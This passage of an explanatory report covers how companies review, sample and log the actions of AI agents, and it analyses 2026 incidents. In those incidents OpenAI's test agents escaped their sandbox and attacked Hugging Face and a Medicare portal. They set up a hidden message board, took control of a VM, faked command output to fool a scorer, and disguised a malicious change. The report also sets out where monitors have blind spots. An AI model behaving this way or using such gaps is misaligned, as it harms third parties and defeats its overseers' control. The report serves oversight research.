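That smaller share comes from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. A separate agent reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer examined 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped for a human in three. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

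Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage review in which a model first gives a one-word verdict, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. The second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, but it raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

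Neither system would likely stop the test sub-agent from skipping the refund test. Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without a check because developers can inspect them later through version control. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation acknowledges that its reviewer sees an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary. Claude Code does review a sub-agent's whole action history before the result goes back to the orchestrator, but that review is designed to catch dangerous actions, and its warning goes to the orchestrator, so the engineer might never see it.

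### False alarms and human attention

Suppose a company runs 10,000 sub-agents a day and 10 of the runs are bad. A reviewer that catches half of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces 5 true alerts and about 500 false ones. If a person needs ten minutes per alert, the company needs more than ten people to read them all.

| Good runs wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are true | Reading time per day |
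|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 500 | 1% | 84 hours |
| 1% | 5 | 100 | 5% | 17.5 hours |
| 0.4% | 5 | 40 | 11% | 7.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 33% | 2.5 hours |

Catching more of the bad runs barely helps with this problem. If a reviewer caught all 10 bad runs but still flagged 5% of the good ones, only 2% of its alerts would be correct.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured applies to single actions, so it isn't directly comparable. If a run contains 50 reviewed actions and false alarms occur independently, about 18% of good runs will trigger at least one. That is tolerable when the agent just retries, but not when every alert goes to a person.

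To decide which findings are worth showing to a person, Trębacz and colleagues weigh the expected benefit against the cost of checking:

value = P(correct) · C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) · C_false alarm.

If checking an alert costs $10, a false alarm does no other harm, and 1% of alerts are true, checking them is worthwhile only when catching a bad run saves more than about $1,000. If 11% are true, the threshold is about $90. OpenAI tuned its reviewer to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool.

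Human time can easily cost more than model use. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model that uses assumed values, estimates that a simple task with ordinary human review at $30 an hour costs $6.93 in total, of which $0.38 is model use.

People also become less careful as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code and received one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. They blocked it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

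Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs. But figures from real use are consistent with the test results. Users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most single actions are presumably harmless, so the low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a few larger decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, which would include the shop's switch to the new database.

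### What sampling can catch

A company can cut all of these costs by reviewing only a random sample of runs. Let s be the share of runs reviewed, d the chance that a review detects a violation, and n the number of runs that contain one. If detections are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − s·d)ⁿ.

With d = 0.5, the results are:

| Runs reviewed | 1 violation | 5 violations | 20 violations |
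|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 50% | 25% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Sampling therefore suits repeated faults. If the test sub-agent habitually skips failing tests, a 10% sample with a 5% chance of catching each skip will probably expose the habit within 20 skips, though it takes 59 to reach a 95% chance. Sampling fails for a single irreversible act, such as deleting the only backup, because the same sample would catch it only 5% of the time.

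The formula overestimates the chance of detection when a reviewer misses the same fault every time. Suppose the reviewer always recognises half the kinds of fault and never recognises the other half. Its average detection rate is still 0.5, but the chance that a 10% sample catches a fault repeated 20 times falls from 64% to 44%. A larger sample would not help the reviewer catch the kinds of fault it never recognises.

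The harness should also choose the sample at random and hide the selection from the orchestrator. If the orchestrator had this information, it could behave differently in the runs that reviewers would not read.

### Full review for irreversible actions

Reviewing every irreversible action and sampling the rest avoids most of the cost of full review. Suppose 200 of the company's 10,000 daily runs include an irreversible action, each review costs $0.60, and reviewers have the same detection and false-alarm rates as before.

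| Policy | Reviews per day | Model cost per day | False alerts per day | Chance of catching one irreversible violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | $6,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Sample 10% of all runs | 1,000 | $600 | 50 | 5% |
| Review all irreversible actions, sample 10% of the rest | 1,180 | $708 | 59 | 50% |

The tiered policy costs $108 a day more than plain sampling and is as good as full review at catching an irreversible violation. It can prevent the harm only if the review happens before the action. Half of the violations still get through, so the company could spend some of what it saves over full review on a second reviewer or a human for those 200 runs. Sampling would still catch repeated faults in the other runs, but more slowly.

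How well the tiers work depends on the rule that assigns actions to them. If the rule wrongly puts 20% of irreversible actions in the sampled group, the chance of catching a violation falls from 50% to 41%. In the migration, a rule based only on command type would have classified the schema sub-agent's second attempt as an ordinary script. Anthropic therefore instructs its reviewer to judge a script by what it will do rather than by the command that starts it. The orchestrator shouldn't assign the tiers, because it could label its own riskiest actions as routine.

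Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend tiering, and complain that engineering budgets, rather than risk, currently determine what companies monitor. They cite Anthropic's filters for harmful model output, which once added 23% to computing costs. The overhead fell to about 1% after the company began running a light check on all traffic and reserving the heavier analysis for suspicious cases.

### Keeping evidence while limiting personal data

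The copy sub-agent moves every customer's name, address and payment history, and a full trace may preserve some of this data for years. Data protection law generally requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Oswal (2026) notes in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* that an audit log collects sensitive data in the component that is hardest to delete it from.

Repeated storage makes this worse. Yu and colleagues searched the saved records for passages from the input files and found that each appeared about eight times under LangGraph. A company deleting one customer's details might therefore have to find them in several places. Reviewers create further copies, and OpenAI's software keeps transcripts of the reviewer's own sessions by default.

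Oswal's design separates the fields of each action into three groups. If an agent sends an email, the log can keep harmless fields such as the number of attachments. It replaces identifying fields with a less revealing version, for example the recipient's domain instead of the full address. The text of the email never reaches the log. Before removing anything, the software computes a fingerprint of the complete action:

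h = H(C(p)),

where p is all the action's original details, C writes them in a standard format and H is the hash function. The company can later change which fields it discloses without invalidating old entries.

Submitting a fingerprint of an action instead of the action itself protects privacy but weakens the evidence. The agent's side computes the fingerprint, so a dishonest harness could submit one for a different action. Oswal argues that a customer running the agent can check the fingerprint against its own local records. An auditor examining the shop's orchestrator would be safer if the second writer computed the fingerprint.

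An auditor can also use a fingerprint only to verify text that somebody has kept. If the shop deletes the schema sub-agent's script after 30 days and keeps the fingerprint for years, an auditor can later establish that a script ran, but not that it changed the refund column. A sensible retention policy would delete the contents of routine runs early and keep those of irreversible actions for as long as a dispute is likely, subject to any legal minimum.

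Fingerprints don't always hide the content, either. If an action contains only "delete customer" and a customer number, anyone with the log can compute the fingerprint for every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but the company must then store that value for future audits. Shortened fields can leak too. Oswal reports that the first version of one of his rules preserved the identifier it was supposed to remove.

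An operator can also delete data from a permanent log by encrypting it and later destroying the key, which makes the text unreadable. In the recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the operator has to destroy or replace the key for the whole batch, not just the key for one entry. The researchers don't claim that this satisfies European data protection law. Compliance may depend on whether the remaining details still identify someone.

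### Records spread over several companies

When a delegation chain crosses company boundaries, the privacy measures also make the records harder to join. The trace identifier that lets an auditor follow a job also lets the participating services track a user's activity. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or giving each service a different one. Using different identifiers prevents tracking but removes the link the auditor needs. Even if a company publishes only a fingerprint in an outside log, the entry reveals that an interaction took place and when.

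Someone also has to bring the records together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives whoever operates the orchestration layer the job of keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. This is practical because that company starts the delegations, but it also puts the company in charge of assembling evidence about its own orchestrator. An outside auditor who collected records directly from each company would be more independent, though every company would have to agree to give access.

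Fingerprints can help when one company has already deleted its copy of a message. In the example of the unwanted business-class ticket, the airline might keep only a fingerprint of the booking agency's request while the agency keeps the text. An auditor could then check the agency's copy against the airline's fingerprint. If both companies deleted the text, matching fingerprints could show that they had exchanged the same message, but not who asked for business class.

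## What records and reviewers caught and missed in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI learned that its own agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face only by comparing its records with Hugging Face's. Two other cases, a break-in at an Australian government portal and a test in Britain, were discovered through different records and at very different speeds.

### The attack on Hugging Face

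According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities, but meant to keep the agents off the internet. They got online through a shared internal service for software packages and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July.

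Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' conduct (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They describe an unsanctioned message board that the agents set up inside the package service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack.

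The agents in this system created layers that OpenAI had not designed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks, and no orchestrator was responsible for their combined work. While it was active, one agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. An auditor who followed only the official delegation chain would have missed this hierarchy.

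Hugging Face's own records revealed the attack first. The company locked the agents out on 13 July, about two days after the first break-in, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had received several earlier signals:

| Date | What OpenAI or its tools noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Staff see an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report mentions none |
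| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual scanning of the internal network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the package service's collapse under heavy agent activity | OpenAI finds that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilds the service and resumes tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual account activity | Responders begin stopping the test five and a half hours later |

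On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion, and it had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. OpenAI therefore made the connection nine days after the first break-in and a week after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion.

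Few agents objected. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's report doesn't attribute any of the company's alerts to a warning from an agent. This lack of reported warnings fits the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, in which most models rarely reported a cheating peer.

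The outside review was only partly independent of OpenAI. The company set the dates, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted anything important that it removed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The researchers give 26 June as the agreed starting date, but almost all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their decisions about the text.

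### The Medicare portal and a British test

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), a single OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. On 10 September, the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare at an address for tips from the public, and staff saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email.

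The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing past training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. The record that revealed them was OpenAI's own and had existed since June. The agency's monitoring apparently raised no alarm. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might not have come to light without the email. The system was not layered and had no second agent that could object.

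Discovery was much faster in a cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute, where unusual outgoing traffic led to containment within an hour. The institute could act on network activity without first reading long transcripts, trusting an agent's account, or waiting for an agent to raise the alarm. Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's incident report as another example of agents using an improvised message board. The test therefore seems to have involved several agents, but a shared board doesn't show that they were organized in layers.

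### Activity through channels nobody records

OpenAI gives its models an official tool for starting sub-agents and exchanging information with them, but even a complete log of that tool would have contained none of the messages on the board. The package service stored those messages as ordinary entries, which nobody was reading as conversation. In the part of the service that Wijk and colleagues studied, about 1.2 million of roughly 20 million entries belonged to messages or files that agents had sent each other.

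It would help to log every shared service, give each agent its own login, and search the logs for text addressed to other agents. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one login for the package service until early July, so the service's records alone did not reliably show which agent had done what. To identify who wrote each message on the later board, Wijk and colleagues had to match the messages with transcripts.

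But agents can switch to another channel. After OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July without the old messages, agents set up a new board within three days. Some also passed files to each other through outside services. Separating the agents' network access would therefore do more than logging alone, though this attack began when agents broke through that kind of separation.

The transcripts were also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when an agent's working environment reset to an earlier state.

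In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents made it appear that one command had run when a different one had. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of this trick, and the agents said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts seem to conflict, unless OpenAI means different runs or another copy of the logs.

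A seal wouldn't expose this kind of tampering, because the harness records the false output as it arrives. A second log writer outside the agent's working environment could, but only if the agent can't reach it. That condition is hard to meet. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox.

### Harm built from permitted steps

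During the attack, one agent listed and read four files that other agents had put in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The files contained output from Hugging Face's compromised servers, but listing and reading them would look harmless in a log of that agent's actions. Most of the attack involved plainly forbidden actions, so this is only a partial example of harm from permitted steps.

The shop's migration could provide a purer example. Suppose the copy sub-agent is allowed to read customer records and write test files, and the test sub-agent is allowed to upload test files to an outside testing service. If the copy sub-agent puts real records in a test file and the test sub-agent uploads it, the shop has leaked customer data even though neither agent exceeded its permissions. A reviewer who checks each action against the rules will approve both. PeerReview's witnesses would too, because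 they treat anything the program allows as correct.

The shop could forbid any single job from combining access to customer data with uploads to outsiders. Such a rule works well for combinations somebody has thought of. Labels that follow data from file to file, like those of Bao and colleagues, could catch less obvious routes, but only for data marked as sensitive.

A reviewer could also read the records of several agents together, which is the most general remedy and the hardest to carry out. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers didn't notice some of these errors for a while and expect others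 remain.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

An agent's explanation of its own conduct is easy to find in a trace but can mislead an auditor about what caused it. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for the test answers and may not have considered this cheating.

Based on the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues proposed a different explanation. The agents had already worked out how to compute the answers, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task.

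An AI analyst labeled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and gave most of them more than one. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as trying to help the group. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully.

The agents' main reason was mistaken, because OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts. The agents could have submitted the computed answers and passed. Even a sincere reason may also leave out what inclined an agent to act this way. OpenAI's review of its training runs suggests two influences that could have affected the agents without their knowledge. Training had rewarded some earlier cheating and probing of infrastructure, and practice with the official collaboration tool had probably carried over to improvised channels.

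Agents sometimes tailor the reasons they give to whoever will read them. One agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The AI analyst that summarised the episode did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The analyst was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so a shared error is one possible explanation.

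Patterns in agents' behaviour are often better evidence than the reasons they give. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this unsolved group. This suggests that impossible tasks led agents to use the board.

A developer can test a suspected cause by changing the conditions and running the task again. When OpenAI used the harness and standing instructions of its commercial products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is preliminary evidence that the conditions mattered, but OpenAI changed several at once and can't tell which one was responsible. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run their own tests on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace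 misconduct to particular training runs. METR's researchers had six days at OpenAI, and tracing the misconduct to its origins in training was outside their agreed scope.

### Harm done before anyone reads the log

At 04:35 on 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face. By 04:38 one of the company's servers had leaked confidential settings, and by 05:04 working credentials were on the message board. The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server that afternoon, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. A reviewer who read the log the next morning could have helped only with the clean-up.

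Even when an alert is prompt, agents can do damage before people respond. On 19 July, OpenAI's tool raised its alarm at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems and took control of an underlying server.

Only a check before the action can prevent the first harmful step. After the incident, OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer on a set of runs from it, and says the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company already knew what had happened and gives no false-alarm rate. The reviewer also checks only requests for extra permissions, so it would miss messages that agents post through a service they are already allowed to use.

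OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But a page helps only if someone then stops the run. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and the responders who investigated it had already identified the message board.

### Evidence that nobody examined

OpenAI's records of the Medicare break-in went unread for weeks. A larger log wouldn't have helped, and a small random sample would probably have missed a single act by one agent among billions of runs. OpenAI had mostly monitored reasoning in internal coding work, not in the research runs where these incidents occurred.

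Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help review a backlog of about 50 petabytes of data. At the storage price assumed earlier, 2 cents per gigabyte, keeping that much data for a month costs about $1 million, roughly the same as two days of the review. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, which gives some idea of how much unread evidence it had.

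Screening every run automatically, then reviewing suspicious ones more closely, would shorten the delay considerably. A first check that takes little compute could flag connections to outside systems that the task doesn't require. It would miss an agent that misuses a site it has permission to visit, and somebody would still have to investigate the alerts.

The response to the 27 June warning failed in a different way, because people examined the evidence and let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warning as one of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that even after the outage on 4 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. A written rule for when to stop a run would help more than another reviewer, especially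 if the people who receive the alert have the authority to apply it.

Finally, a finding has to reach the people affected. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia about a breach it had already documented. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more facts first. A fixed deadline for notifying victims would limit this delay, but the notification period could begin only once someone had recognised the incident.

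### What the developers changed

OpenAI says it now monitors the reasoning and actions of its most advanced models during training, testing and internal coding work. It aims to cover every run in which a model has access to tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

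This rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. It would have been too slow to stop the first credential theft on 11 July, which took minutes, unless an earlier sign had triggered it.

Monitoring agents' reasoning also works only while they write openly about what they are doing. The agents in July did so even when they planned to deceive the scorer, and one wrote that its thoughts weren't necessarily logged. Future agents that expect someone to read their reasoning might be less open.

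Other changes don't depend on what agents write. OpenAI is adding sensors to the machines that run its agents, setting the same minimum level of monitoring across its research systems, and placing decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. It is also specifying who may halt a run and who must be told about an incident.

Kwon told the Australian hearing that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said the alarm had allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, whereas the warning in the Medicare case took 12 weeks. The company has also promised to notify victims even before it fully understands an incident.

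Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. The company based that statement on its own search of its own records.
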